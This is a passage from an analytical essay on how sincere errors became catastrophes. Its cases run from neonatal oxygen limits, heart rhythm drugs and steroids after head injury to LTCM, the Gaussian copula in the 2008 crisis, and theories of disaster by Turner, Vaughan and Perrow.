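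Hospitals then began limiting premature babies to less than 40% oxygen. The similar death rates in the trial made this look safe, but the trial had enrolled only babies who had survived two days, and many babies with failing lungs die sooner. Doctors still could not measure the oxygen in a baby's blood, so they applied one limit to babies with very different needs.

Over the next 20 years, more than 150,000 premature babies died because their lungs could not supply enough oxygen. The physiologist Kenneth Cross estimated that 16 babies died for each one whose sight was saved by the limit on oxygen. Neither number reliably measures the harm, because some of the 150,000 would have died however much oxygen they had received, and Cross's ratio does not come from a randomised comparison. Modern trials support the idea that too little oxygen kills. *New Aspects on the Treatment of Retinopathy of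 Prematurity* describes a meta-analysis that pooled several trials comparing two targets for oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's oxygen-carrying capacity in use. More babies died with a target of 85–89% than with a target of 91–95%.

The trial's finding about blindness was correct, but doctors wrongly assumed that it also covered survival from birth. This second error may have killed more babies than the first had blinded.

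### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, so they seemed likely to save lives. The beats were a surrogate outcome, something doctors measure because it is quicker than waiting to see who lives. A surrogate can mislead if the treatment also affects survival in some other way. Doctors could watch the extra beats disappear from a patient's recording, which looked like direct proof that the treatment had worked.

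The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved flecainide in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report that includes a history of the drug, notes that early safety data had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease. That concern led to the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987.

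CAST enrolled 1,498 people who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and whose hearts produced at least six extra beats an hour. Researchers gave 755 encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. After an average of ten months, the death rate was about 2.5 times as high in the drug group as in the placebo group, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 4.5, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. The organisers stopped both drugs in 1989 and published fuller results in 1991. They continued testing a third drug, moricizine, until 1992, when they stopped that trial because the drug was also killing patients.

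Guidelines later advised against flecainide and similar drugs for people with many other heart conditions, including some that CAST had not studied. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that this went beyond the evidence. It adds that few patients in CAST had had their blocked arteries reopened or bypassed, as many would today. The criticism is fair, but the drugs' safety in the patients CAST didn't study would still have to be tested.

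### Steroids after head injury

Swelling after a head injury raises the pressure inside the skull and can cut off the brain's blood supply. Steroids reduce inflammation, and they seemed to protect the brain in animal studies. *Therapy of traumatic brain injury by modern agents and traditional Chinese medicine* reports that doctors used steroids for these injuries for more than forty years.

The CRASH trial tested the steroid methylprednisolone on adults with reduced consciousness, within eight hours of a head injury, at 239 hospitals around the world. Half received the steroid for 48 hours and half a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. The organisers had planned to enrol 20,000 people but stopped at 10,008 after the data monitoring committee showed them the results so far in May 2004, according to *Critical care management of severe traumatic brain injury in adults*.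 *Clinical Management in Traumatic Brain Injury* and *Recent advances in traumatic brain injury* give the outcomes.

| Outcome | Steroid | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Died within two weeks | 1,052 (21.1%) | 893 (17.9%) |
| Died within six months | 1,248 (25.7%) | 1,075 (22.3%) |
| Died or had a severe disability | 38.1% | 36.3% |

The difference in the last row is small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in deaths are not. Nobody knows exactly why more patients died. Steroids raise blood sugar and weaken the immune system, and doctors in the trial did not treat these complications systematically. At the six-month rates, treating 30,000 patients would cause about 1,000 extra deaths, so decades of use probably killed thousands of people.

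*Use of the Oxford Handicap Scale at hospital discharge*, a later analysis of data from the CRASH trial, notes that every investigator needed an ethics committee's approval before enrolling anyone. A doctor who gave steroids to all head injury patients outside the trial did not need approval.

### Hormones after menopause

Hormone therapy for menopause is a harder case, because regulators have since revised their warnings about it. OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) reports that more than a quarter of American women took oestrogen in the 1990s, alone or with a second hormone. They expected it to relieve hot flushes and protect them from heart disease and dementia. Much of the evidence came from women who had chosen to take hormones, and they tended to be healthier and better off than those who had not. This difference, known as the healthy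 adopter effect, can make a useless or harmful pill look protective.

The Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned more than 26,000 women to hormones or a placebo. Its first results, in 2002, linked the combined hormone pill to more strokes, blood clots and breast cancers. The added risk to any one woman was small, about eight extra breast cancers a year for every 10,000 women. The FDA put a boxed warning, its most serious type, on all oestrogen drugs. Prescriptions fell steeply, even among younger women who wanted relief from symptoms.

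The women in the trial were 63 on average, more than ten years past the usual age of menopause. Later analyses found more favourable results for women who had started hormones within ten years of menopause. In November 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that the FDA would begin to remove the boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia. The FDA approved new labels for six products in February 2026 and for three more in October, although EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) notes that warnings about heart disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere in the prescribing information for those three.

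The case for narrowing the warning is good, because a result in women in their sixties is weak evidence about a woman of 50 with hot flushes, much as a trial of two-day-old babies was weak evidence about babies just born. HHS also says that women who start early may cut their risk of heart disease by as much as 50% and of Alzheimer's disease by 35%, but those claims need much more caution. According to the law firm Manatt's *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy*, none of the studies cited for removing the warnings was a large randomised trial with a placebo group.

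The FDA consulted an informal expert panel in July 2025 but did not hold a formal advisory committee meeting. HHS called the original rise in breast cancer statistically non-significant, but the rise was of borderline significance in 2002 and became clearer with longer follow-up. Consultant360 reports that the American Society of Clinical Oncology still advises against hormones that act on the whole body for women who have had breast cancer.

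None of this supports the original reason for giving hormones to so many women, which was to prevent chronic disease. A 2013 overview of the trial concluded that hormones are not suitable for that purpose, and the new labels don't approve them for it.

### How long correction took

| Practice | Became common | Corrected | Correction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laying babies on their front | Mid-1950s | 1988–1991 | About 35 years |
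| Unrestricted oxygen | About 1940 | 1954 | About 15 years |
| Oxygen limited to 40% | Mid-1950s | Mid-1970s | About 20 years |
| Rhythm drugs after a heart attack | After 1985 | 1989 | Up to 4 years |
| Steroids after head injury | 1970s or earlier | 2004 | About 30 years or more |
| Hormones to prevent disease | 1990s or earlier | 2002 | About 10 years or more |

These dates are approximate, because practices spread and die out gradually. Still, how long each practice lasted had little to do with how much harm it did. Front sleeping roughly tripled the odds of death and the heart drugs more than doubled the death rate, yet the advice on sleeping lasted about nine times as long. Researchers began a large trial of the heart drugs two years after the FDA approved the first of them. Doctors generally changed course once they had a clear result, which suggests that they had sincerely believed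 in what they were doing.

### How often tested treatments fail

Researchers have tried to count medical reversals, cases in which a good study finds an established practice no better than doing less or using an older method. *A decade of reversal* (Vinay Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading journal. Of the 363 that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) reversed it, 138 (38%) supported it and the rest were inconclusive. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* applied a similar method to cancer journals.

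The share of reversals depends heavily on which studies go into the total. The percentages below come from the counts in each paper.

| Review | Reversals | Share of all studies of a treatment or practice | Share of studies testing an established practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 146 | 11% | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 13% | 24% |
| Cancer journals | 64 | 4% | 13% |

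Researchers tend to test practices that someone already doubts, not accepted ones like setting a broken leg, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. The first of these reviews therefore doesn't show what share of all current medical practices are ineffective, although Advisory Board (2013), a health care research firm, reported it as showing that about 40% may be. Many reversed practices were useless or needlessly expensive rather than deadly, and some of the reversals may themselves be wrong. Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for systematic reviews of their 396 practices and found that reviews confirmed the reversal for only 209. For most of the others, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist.

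The true error rate could be lower or higher than any of these figures, because they cover only practices that someone has tested. Even the advice to lay babies on their front could not have been on the list of 396, since Gilbert and colleagues found no randomised trial of it.

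## Models that changed the risk they measured: LTCM and the crisis of 2008

The danger of a financial investment depends partly on how many other people have made it, because they may all try to sell at once. A risk model can therefore be accurate at first and become false because many people act on it. The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts was different, because the danger to each baby did not depend on how many doctors recommended it.

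A risk model that fails because it becomes popular does no harm in its early years. Its first users make money, others copy them, and their combined trading changes how prices move. The data behind the model are genuine, but they come from a time before the copying began. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, a study of how banks used such models, call it "counterperformativity" when using a model makes it less accurate. Song Jian's population projections, by contrast, were wrong from the start and would have misled China's leaders even if nobody else had seen them.

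### Leverage and value at risk

Leverage is the ratio of an investor's assets to the investor's own money. Someone who puts in $1 million, borrows $24 million and buys $25 million of bonds has leverage of 25 to 1. If the bonds rise by 1%, the investor gains $250,000, or 25% before interest. If they fall by 4%, the investor loses the whole $1 million. The investor may have to sell well before that, because lenders usually demand more collateral as prices fall.

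Value at risk (VaR) is a common estimate of how much a portfolio could lose. If the one-day VaR is $10 million at 99% confidence, losses should exceed $10 million on only one day in a hundred. GlobalCapital's *Value-at-Risk and Market Crashes* gives the terms of the standard formula, which assumes that gains and losses follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. In slightly different notation, it is:

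VaR = z × √t × √[ΣΣ V(i) × V(j) × σ(i) × σ(j) × ρ(i,j)]

V(i) is the value of holding i, and σ(i) is its volatility, the standard deviation of its annual percentage returns. The correlation ρ(i,j) measures how closely holdings i and j move together, from −1 (always in opposite directions) through 0 (no connection) to 1 (in step). The double sum covers every pair of holdings, including each holding paired with itself. The time t is in years, and z sets the confidence level and is 2.33 for 99%.

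Suppose a fund has ten holdings, and the daily gain or loss on each has a standard deviation of $1 million. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, the standard deviation for the whole fund is √(10 + 90ρ) million dollars.

| Correlation between holdings | Standard deviation of the fund | One-day VaR at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.2 million | $7.4 million |
| 0.1 | $4.4 million | $10.2 million |
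| 0.3 | $6.1 million | $14.2 million |
| 0.7 | $8.5 million | $19.9 million |

VaR almost doubles when the correlation rises from 0.1 to 0.7, even though each holding is equally risky in every row. VaR also doesn't measure how bad the hundredth day could be. Banking regulators partly allowed for such weaknesses by requiring banks that used these models to hold capital of at least three times their VaR.

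### Long-Term Capital Management

John Meriwether, widely considered the best bond trader of his generation, launched the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1994. His partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on pricing options. The fund looked for pairs of assets that ought to have similar prices but didn't.

*Arbitrage*, MacKenzie's 2006 book chapter based largely on interviews with traders, gives the example of Royal Dutch and Shell, two companies that split the profits of a single oil group 60:40. In 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than that split implied. LTCM bought Shell shares and sold borrowed Royal Dutch shares, so it would profit if the gap closed, whatever happened to the price of oil.

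Gaps like this are small, so LTCM needed leverage to make them worthwhile. In one trade it used $100–125 million of its own money to hold a $5 billion position. The trade earned $35 million in eight months or less, which was 0.7% of the position but about 30% of the money LTCM had put in.

At the end of 1997 the fund returned about $2.7 billion to its investors without shrinking its positions, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999). This left it with $4.8 billion of capital. The following August it had more than $125 billion in assets, over 25 times that capital. Such leverage was normal on Wall Street, where the five biggest investment banks averaged 27 to 1 at the end of 1998.

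LTCM's managers made their risk model more cautious than their data suggested. Over five years, the correlations between their trades had typically been 0.1 or lower, but they used about 0.3 in the model. The model predicted that the fund's value would fluctuate by 14.5% a year, and the actual figure was 11%. They also worked out what would happen if stock markets crashed or Italy defaulted. In early 1998, according to *ltcm speaks* (2007), they adjusted the portfolio to keep the standard deviation of its daily profit or loss at about $45 million.

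Meanwhile, other firms had started making the same trades. LTCM tried to keep its positions secret, but rivals could often work them out, and managers elsewhere were asking their traders why they couldn't make as much money. MacKenzie calls the resulting mass of overlapping positions a "superportfolio". It formed without anyone planning it, and the same could happen if many firms took the advice of one AI model.

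On 7 July 1998 Salomon Brothers, Meriwether's former employer, announced that it was closing its American arbitrage desk. It sold the desk's positions quickly, and prices moved against everyone who held similar ones. On 17 August Russia defaulted on its rouble debt, and investors around the world rushed into safer assets. LTCM had expected that if price gaps widened, other traders would narrow them by buying the cheaper assets. But many of those traders already held the same positions and were losing money on them, so they sold. The gaps widened further, which caused more losses and more selling.

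On 21 August LTCM lost $550 million, about twelve times its modelled daily standard deviation. If its results had followed a normal distribution, a loss that large would be unlikely to happen even once in the lifetime of the universe. The correlations between its trades had jumped to around 0.7. Over the month it lost $1.8 billion, or 44% of its capital, and its leverage rose above 50 to 1 because it had so little capital left.

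### Was LTCM's model wrong from the start?

In *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, Jorion (2000) argues that the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short history and concentrated its bets. The President's Working Group likewise found that LTCM was diversified across markets but not across strategies. Even without imitators, most of its trades would have lost money together if investors everywhere began to prefer safe assets that were easy to sell.

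MacKenzie's evidence for the superportfolio comes from comparing prices that a general rush to safety should have affected equally. LTCM had sold large numbers of five-year options on the main American, British, French, Swiss and German share indices, but not on Japan's. The volatility implied by the prices of such options rose by 7 to 9.5 percentage points in those five markets, but by only 4.7 in Japan. The attacks of 11 September 2001 caused another rush to safety. By then firms had perhaps a tenth as much capital in such trades, and Meriwether's new fund, with a similar but much smaller portfolio, roughly broke even that month.

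The comparisons cover only six share indices, and the shocks of 1998 and 2001 differed in other ways. Still, the results are hard to explain if LTCM's imitators made no difference. The fund's model probably had a flaw from the start that the imitators made much worse.

VaR may have added to the selling. When prices become more volatile, the VaR of an unchanged portfolio rises, and a trading desk that exceeds its limit has to sell. If many desks have similar limits, their sales make prices even more volatile. MacKenzie considers this a possible factor in 1998, but Jorion disputes that the capital rules based on VaR had this effect.

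### The run on the fund and its rescue

On 2 September Meriwether faxed the fund's investors to report the August losses and invite them to put in more money. The fax was on the internet within minutes. LTCM owned a few "hurricane bonds", which pass the cost of storm damage from insurers to investors, and their price fell by 20% that day even though hurricanes had become no more likely. Banks that had bought options from LTCM expected it to fail, so they valued the options as high as they plausibly could to collect more collateral from it. This cost the fund around $1 billion and brought the failure closer.

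LTCM estimated that if it defaulted, its 17 largest trading partners could lose $3–5 billion in total. On 23 September fourteen financial firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks but supplied no money. The original owners kept a stake worth about $400 million, and the new owners had sold off the portfolio by December 1999.

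The rescue kept LTCM's failure well short of a catastrophe. *Long-Term Capital Management*, a 1999 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that regulators had focused on individual firms and markets and not dealt with the links between them. In 2008, those links were among the main reasons losses on American mortgages threatened the world's banks.

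### Mortgages, tranches and a bad year

In the early 2000s, American lenders sold many of their home loans to banks, which combined them into pools and sold securities that paid out as the borrowers repaid. The banks divided each pool's securities into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche lost money first and paid the most interest. The top tranche lost money only after those below it had lost everything, so credit rating agencies could give it their best rating, AAA, even when the loans were risky. Whether the top tranche deserved that rating depended largely on how likely the loans were to default together.

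Take a pool of 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and a tranche that loses money only if more than ten default. If the loans are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1%. Suppose instead that one year in ten is a bad year, when many borrowers get into trouble at once.

| | Chance of such a year | Each loan's chance of default | Chance that more than ten default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad year | 10% | 27.5% | Almost 100% |
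| Other years | 90% | 2.5% | Almost 0% |
| Overall | | 5% | About 10% |

The average loan is no riskier than before, but the tranche is about ten times as likely to lose money. Records from ordinary years alone would make the risk look even lower, since they would show a default rate of only 2.5% and leave out the bad year.

### The Gaussian copula

A copula is a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one. Actuaries had used copulas to allow for the fact that a husband or wife is more likely to die soon after the other. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, applied the idea to borrowers. Li called it "obviously not realistic" to treat defaults as independent, because they rise in recessions. For two borrowers, the Gaussian, or normal, copula is:

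C(u, v) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v), ρ)

u and v are the two borrowers' chances of defaulting within a given period, and C is the chance that both do. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a point on the standard bell curve, so 5% becomes −1.645. Φ₂ is the chance that two bell-curve variables with correlation ρ both fall below the points for u and v. If each borrower has a 5% chance of default, the chance that both default is 0.25% when ρ is 0, about 0.7% when ρ is 0.3, and 5% when ρ is 1.

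MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, trace the first model of this family to Oldrich Vasicek, a mathematician who worked out a simple version between 1987 and 1991. For a very large pool of similar loans, each with default probability p, the chance that more than a share x of them default is:

1 − Φ{[√(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x) − Φ⁻¹(p)] ÷ √ρ}

Φ is the cumulative probability under the standard bell curve, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. When p is 5%, the formula gives these probabilities that more than 30% of the loans default.

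| Correlation ρ | Chance that more than 30% default |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 1 in 7,000 |
| 0.3 | About 1 in 72 |
| 0.7 | About 1 in 19 |

A top tranche could look almost perfectly safe or quite dangerous, depending on a number that was very hard to estimate from data.

### How mortgage tranches got top ratings

The losses that crippled large banks came mostly from securities built out of other securities. Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) are tranches of a pool of bonds or loans. Some banks filled the pools with the middle tranches of mortgage securities, which had mediocre ratings such as BBB, and divided the pools into tranches again. Most of the result could then get an AAA rating.

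At the rating agencies, one group of analysts rated the mortgage securities in these CDOs, and another then rated the CDOs themselves, using much the same method as for pools of company debt. In 2001 Standard & Poor's set the correlation between securities backed by the same kind of loan at 0.3, the figure it used for companies in the same industry. The agencies took default rates from historical records. For subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with poor credit, the records started only in the 1990s and covered one mild recession and almost continuously rising house prices.

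A CDO built from 100 tranches like the one in the example, each from a different pool and each with a 10% chance of losing money, shows why the second layer was so dangerous. Its top tranche loses money only if more than half of the 100 fail. With a correlation of 0.3, the chance of this is about 1% under Vasicek's formula. But if a national fall in house prices hits every pool in the same year, all 100 tranches fail together, so the true chance is 10% and spreading the money over 100 pools gives no protection.

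The model was wrong from the start, but using the ratings also made the securities riskier. Anyone could download Standard & Poor's software and check which pools would get a large AAA tranche. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pools that would still get one, and investors generally consider the highest-yielding securities the riskiest. As reliance on the ratings grew, CDO managers also bought up the middle tranches of subprime securities, displacing buyers who had traditionally examined the underlying loans carefully, so fewer people checked the loans.

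In 2011 the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. But the economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig calculated in 2018 that AAA mortgage securities had lost only about 2.3% on average by 2013. The CDOs built from mortgage securities did far worse. Standard & Poor's had put the chance of an AAA CDO defaulting within five years at about 0.12%, but Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that about 28% of them defaulted.

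Four firms lost a total of $115 billion on CDOs made from mortgage and similar securities: Citigroup lost $34 billion, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion. Millions of people lost their jobs in the recession that followed.

### Did a formula cause the crisis?

In the *Wired* article *The Formula that Killed Wall Street*, Salmon (2009) blames Li's copula for much of the disaster. In his account, the formula became so entrenched and profitable that people largely ignored warnings about its limits, until the crisis "swallowed up trillions of dollars".

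MacKenzie and Spears interviewed 114 people who worked with such models or in the markets that used them. Their most useful evidence comes from eight interviews with modellers before the crisis, when nobody yet had a reason to avoid blame. Five of the eight gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four disliked it, including two who had made important contributions to it, and the fifth admitted that it tended to underestimate extreme events. One called it "fundamentally flawed", but with one exception they all kept using it.

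Modellers used the standard formula largely because of how banks calculated profits and bonuses. A trader who sold a ten-year deal wanted to count the expected profit at once, since few traders would still be at the bank ten years later. In the market's early days, one interviewee said, a trader might sell for $100 something that the bank's own system valued at $70, and could record a profit of $20 million on a single deal. Accountants would accept only valuations from a model they trusted, which usually meant the one that every other bank used. A modeller with a better formula would have produced prices and hedges that looked wrong to the accountants and risk controllers, and might have lost money for years before the formula proved right.

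An early warning came in May 2005, when Standard & Poor's cut its ratings of General Motors and Ford to junk. Many hedge funds had made the same bet, selling insurance on the lowest tranches of company debt and buying it on the middle ones. One large fund apparently began to close its position, which moved prices against the others, and they started closing theirs too. This was the same mechanism as in 1998. On some days no value of the correlation could make the standard copula match market prices. Banks kept using the model after the trouble passed.

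The fatal losses came from mortgage CDOs, not from the traders and modellers who used the most sophisticated copulas. Those specialists dealt mainly in company debt, where a bad loss was around a billion dollars, while it took $20–50 billion to destroy a global bank. Other departments often handled the mortgage CDOs, and many people bought them on the strength of the rating. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model the firm used, he got a blank stare, because the firm had no model of its own.

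This evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that one equation fooled Wall Street, but models may still have mattered. Goldman Sachs, unlike most of its rivals, estimated the risk of mortgage CDOs from market prices instead of historical defaults. MacKenzie and Spears suggest that this may partly explain why the bank began to get out of subprime mortgages in late 2006. Lawsuits prevented them from interviewing the people involved, so this is only a hypothesis.

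### How far was it a sincere error?

LTCM's managers seem to have been sincere. They told investors to expect more volatility than their own model predicted, and Rahl, in *Value-at-Risk*, writes that they also disclosed the $45 million daily figure. The partners lost most of their own stake. MacKenzie could find hardly anyone, inside or outside the fund, who had demonstrably called it reckless before the crisis. However, the President's Working Group notes that higher leverage meant higher fees for the managers, and that LTCM told lenders very little about its positions. The fees gave the managers a motive for optimism, but there is little sign that they doubted their model.

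The crisis of 2008 is a much more mixed case, because different people knew different things. Many modellers criticised the copula in private but used it at work, so they fail the test of saying the same thing in private as in public. The people who searched for the riskiest pool that could still get an AAA rating were deliberately exploiting the model's errors. The rating analysts are harder to judge. They had little data on correlation and may have believed their estimates, but the banks whose securities they rated were paying for the ratings.

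The most sincere believers were probably the investors and senior executives who took AAA to mean safe. Citigroup and AIG would hardly have taken on so much of the risk if their leaders had expected each company to lose more than $30 billion. These investors and executives resembled China's planners in 1958, who believed the false harvest reports, although the bankers who built the CDOs were mostly motivated by bonuses rather than fear of punishment.

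## What turned errors into catastrophes

Most sincere errors do little damage. The table compares the five groups of cases by six features that might explain why these errors became catastrophes.

| Feature | China's famine | One-child policy | Chernobyl | Harmful treatments | LTCM and 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong working model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distorted or missing feedback | Yes: false harvest reports | Partly: hidden births, and effects that took decades to appear | Yes: operators did not know about the rods | Yes: no comparison group | Yes: records mostly from good years |
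| Silenced dissent | Yes | Partly: critics could speak but lost the argument | Partly: operators got only a vague version of the warnings | Mostly absent | Mostly absent |
| Application everywhere at once | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | No: one reactor exploded, though others had the same fault | Partly: practices spread over years | Yes, because firms copied one another |
| Long correction time | Two to three years | 35 years | No: the explosion took seconds | From under 4 years to about 35 | Weeks for LTCM, years for mortgages |
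| Irreversible harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: mostly money and jobs |

Every case has a wrong working model and some failure of feedback. Many harmless errors have both too, so these features explain why people went wrong better than they explain the size of the damage. Irreversible harm is common in the table partly because most catastrophes, as defined here, involve deaths.

In most of these cases, people could object, but nobody had to act on their objections. Critics routinely risked their careers or lives only during the famine. Liang Zhongtang argued against the one-child limit for years and even got a trial of his own plan. Bankers complained freely about the Gaussian copula but kept using it.

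### How large an error grows

A simple formula gives the rough size of a continuing harm:

harm = people exposed × yearly harm per person × years until correction

Suppose a government tries a harmful policy on 1% of its people and stops after one year. The pilot does one three-hundredth of the harm of applying the policy to everyone for three years, because it affects a hundredth of the people for a third of the time.

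The table below applies the formula to two of the cases, using round numbers. It uses a famine death toll of 30 million, near the middle of the range of estimates, and adds a hypothetical pilot of the same policies.

| | People exposed | Yearly deaths per 1,000 people | Years | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's famine | 650 million | 15 | 3 | About 30 million |
| The same policies, tried on 1% of China for a year | 6.5 million | 15 | 1 | About 100,000 |
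| Advice to lay babies on their front, England and Wales | 640,000 babies at a time | 1 | 18 | About 11,000 |

Even the pilot would have been a catastrophe, so small trials are not automatically safe. But in practice it would probably have killed far fewer people, because the rest of the country could have sent grain. The yearly harm to each person often depends on how many others are exposed. LTCM's trades, for example, became more dangerous as other firms copied them.

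The formula doesn't suit a sudden accident like Chernobyl. The expected harm there is the number of machines multiplied by each machine's yearly chance of failure, the damage per failure, and the years until someone fixes the fault. The formula also leaves out harm that continues after the error is corrected. China now allows three children per couple, but it cannot add workers to the generation born under the one-child limit.

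Most of the six features matter because they change one of the numbers in the formula. A wrong working model makes a policy harmful, and applying the policy everywhere exposes more people to it. Bad feedback and silenced dissent make it take longer to correct.

### Local knowledge and state power

Some of the best-known theories of planning failure concern what a planner can know. The economist Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge is about "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is half empty. A central office can't get this knowledge from statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality. Prices communicate it better. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of users economise, though hardly any of them know why the price rose.

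Hayek's argument explains why honest officials would not have solved all of Beijing's problems. Even with accurate provincial totals, Beijing would not have known which villages were short of food, and with the grain markets closed, it could not have learned this from prices. The argument also fits the one-child policy, since any villager could have explained why a couple with one daughter would want another child.

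But Hayek's argument fits medicine badly. Doctors saw their own patients, yet it took statistics from 239 hospitals to show that steroids were killing patients with head injuries, which is nearly the opposite of what his argument would suggest. Hayek did accept that a body of well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge. The 2008 financial crisis is a harder case for his argument, because it arose in markets, where many separate firms relied on the same ratings.

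The political scientist James Scott added power to the explanation. His *Seeing Like a State* (1998) gives four conditions for the worst disasters of state planning:

- The state simplifies society and nature so that officials can count and manage them.
- Its leaders have great confidence that science can redesign society, a belief Scott calls high modernism.
- The state is authoritarian and willing to use its full power to carry out the design.
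- Civil society is too weak to resist.

Eliason quotes Scott's claim that "All four are necessary for a full-fledged disaster." *Authoritarian High Modernism*, a chapter of the book, adds that utopian hopes are not dangerous in themselves but become so when the rulers who hold them have no commitment to democracy or civil rights.

One of Scott's examples is Tanzania, where Julius Nyerere's government moved about five million farmers and their families into new villages between 1973 and 1976. Nyerere wanted to give them schools, clean water and tractors. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999), a review of Scott's book, reports that many of the villages had poor soil or were so far from the fields that farmers could not guard their crops, and that crowding encouraged cholera. Peasants undid part of the plan by running away, smuggling and working slowly, and the damage would have been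 worse if the state had been strong enough to stop them.

DeLong complains that Scott mostly repeats Hayek without giving him credit. That is fair on local knowledge, but Hayek's essay has no equivalent of Scott's last two conditions, which help explain why some bad plans kill people and others only waste money. Scott's theory fits the famine very well and the one-child policy fairly well. But he was writing only about projects that states impose, and his four conditions are not necessary for catastrophes in general. The advice to lay babies on their front killed tens of thousands in free countries, where nobody had to follow it.

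### Warnings that nobody acted on

In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner described an "incubation period" that organisations go through before a disaster. During this period, which often lasts years, events that contradict accepted beliefs about a hazard pile up without anyone noticing what they mean. Then an incident sets off the disaster and exposes them all at once.

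*Barry Turner*, a retrospective on Turner's work, gives his explanation of why people miss warning signs. They hold rigid beliefs, concentrate on a smaller problem that hides the larger one, or dismiss complaints from outsiders. Information gets lost between departments, safety rules go out of date, and people are reluctant to fear the worst.

Turner also argued that one person's mistake rarely causes a disaster unless it can draw on the resources of a large organisation. An error near the top spreads in an orderly way, through what he called "the amplifying power of any ordered organizational hierarchy". In China, orders to collect too much grain reached every province through the same chain of command that could have delivered relief grain.

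Chernobyl is a nearly perfect example of Turner's incubation, since the warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina began more than ten years before the explosion. Front sleeping is another, because nobody combined the early studies for decades. Turner's theory explains the famine less well after mid-1959, when leaders had received the warnings and punished the man who delivered one.

Sometimes people notice a warning but gradually stop treating it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings that sealed the joints of a booster rocket had failed in cold weather. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had objected to the launch, and NASA managers had overruled them.

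A presidential commission blamed the Challenger disaster on flawed decisions, and its report suggested that managers had broken NASA's rules to keep to the schedule. Vaughan recalls in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that she started with the same view. She then checked the three most controversial apparent violations against NASA's own procedures, found that the managers had followed the rules, and concluded that the disaster was "mistake, not misconduct".

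In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains how the danger came to look normal. The rings had been eroding for years, but a flight with damage was often followed by one with less damage or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. They blamed unusually bad damage on circumstances that were unlikely to recur. Eventually erosion became so common that it seemed part of how the shuttle worked. Nobody hid it, but senior officials depended on the project engineers to tell them how serious it was. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of similar reasoning about foam that broke off during launch.

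In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, Allinson objects that Vaughan makes the launch sound like routine business carried out by people who were only cogs. His objection has merit, because the engineers who opposed the launch had plainly not come to see the danger as normal. Still, her account fits several other cases. Banks kept using the Gaussian copula after it failed to match market prices in May 2005, and Chernobyl's crew had run the reactor below its required margin on the morning before the explosion without visible harm. Her account does not fit the medical cases, where doctors usually had no anomaly to get used to.

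Challenger also helps to separate what causes an error from what determines how much harm it does. NASA had a wrong working model, received misleading feedback and overruled dissent, but the death toll was seven because only seven people were on board.

### Accidents without an obvious warning

Turner's approach assumes there were warnings to find. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems there may be none. If a system is complex, small faults can combine in ways nobody expects. If it is also tightly coupled, each step follows the last so quickly that operators can't intervene. Accidents are then a normal result of how the system works, and extra safety devices may add to the complexity.

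Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. It began with several faults, none of them remarkable by itself, which Downer (2010) describes in *Anatomy of a Disaster*. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves that supplied cooling water. The backup valves happened to be closed, and a tag hanging from a switch covered the light that would have shown operators this. A relief valve then malfunctioned, and its indicator gave a false reading.

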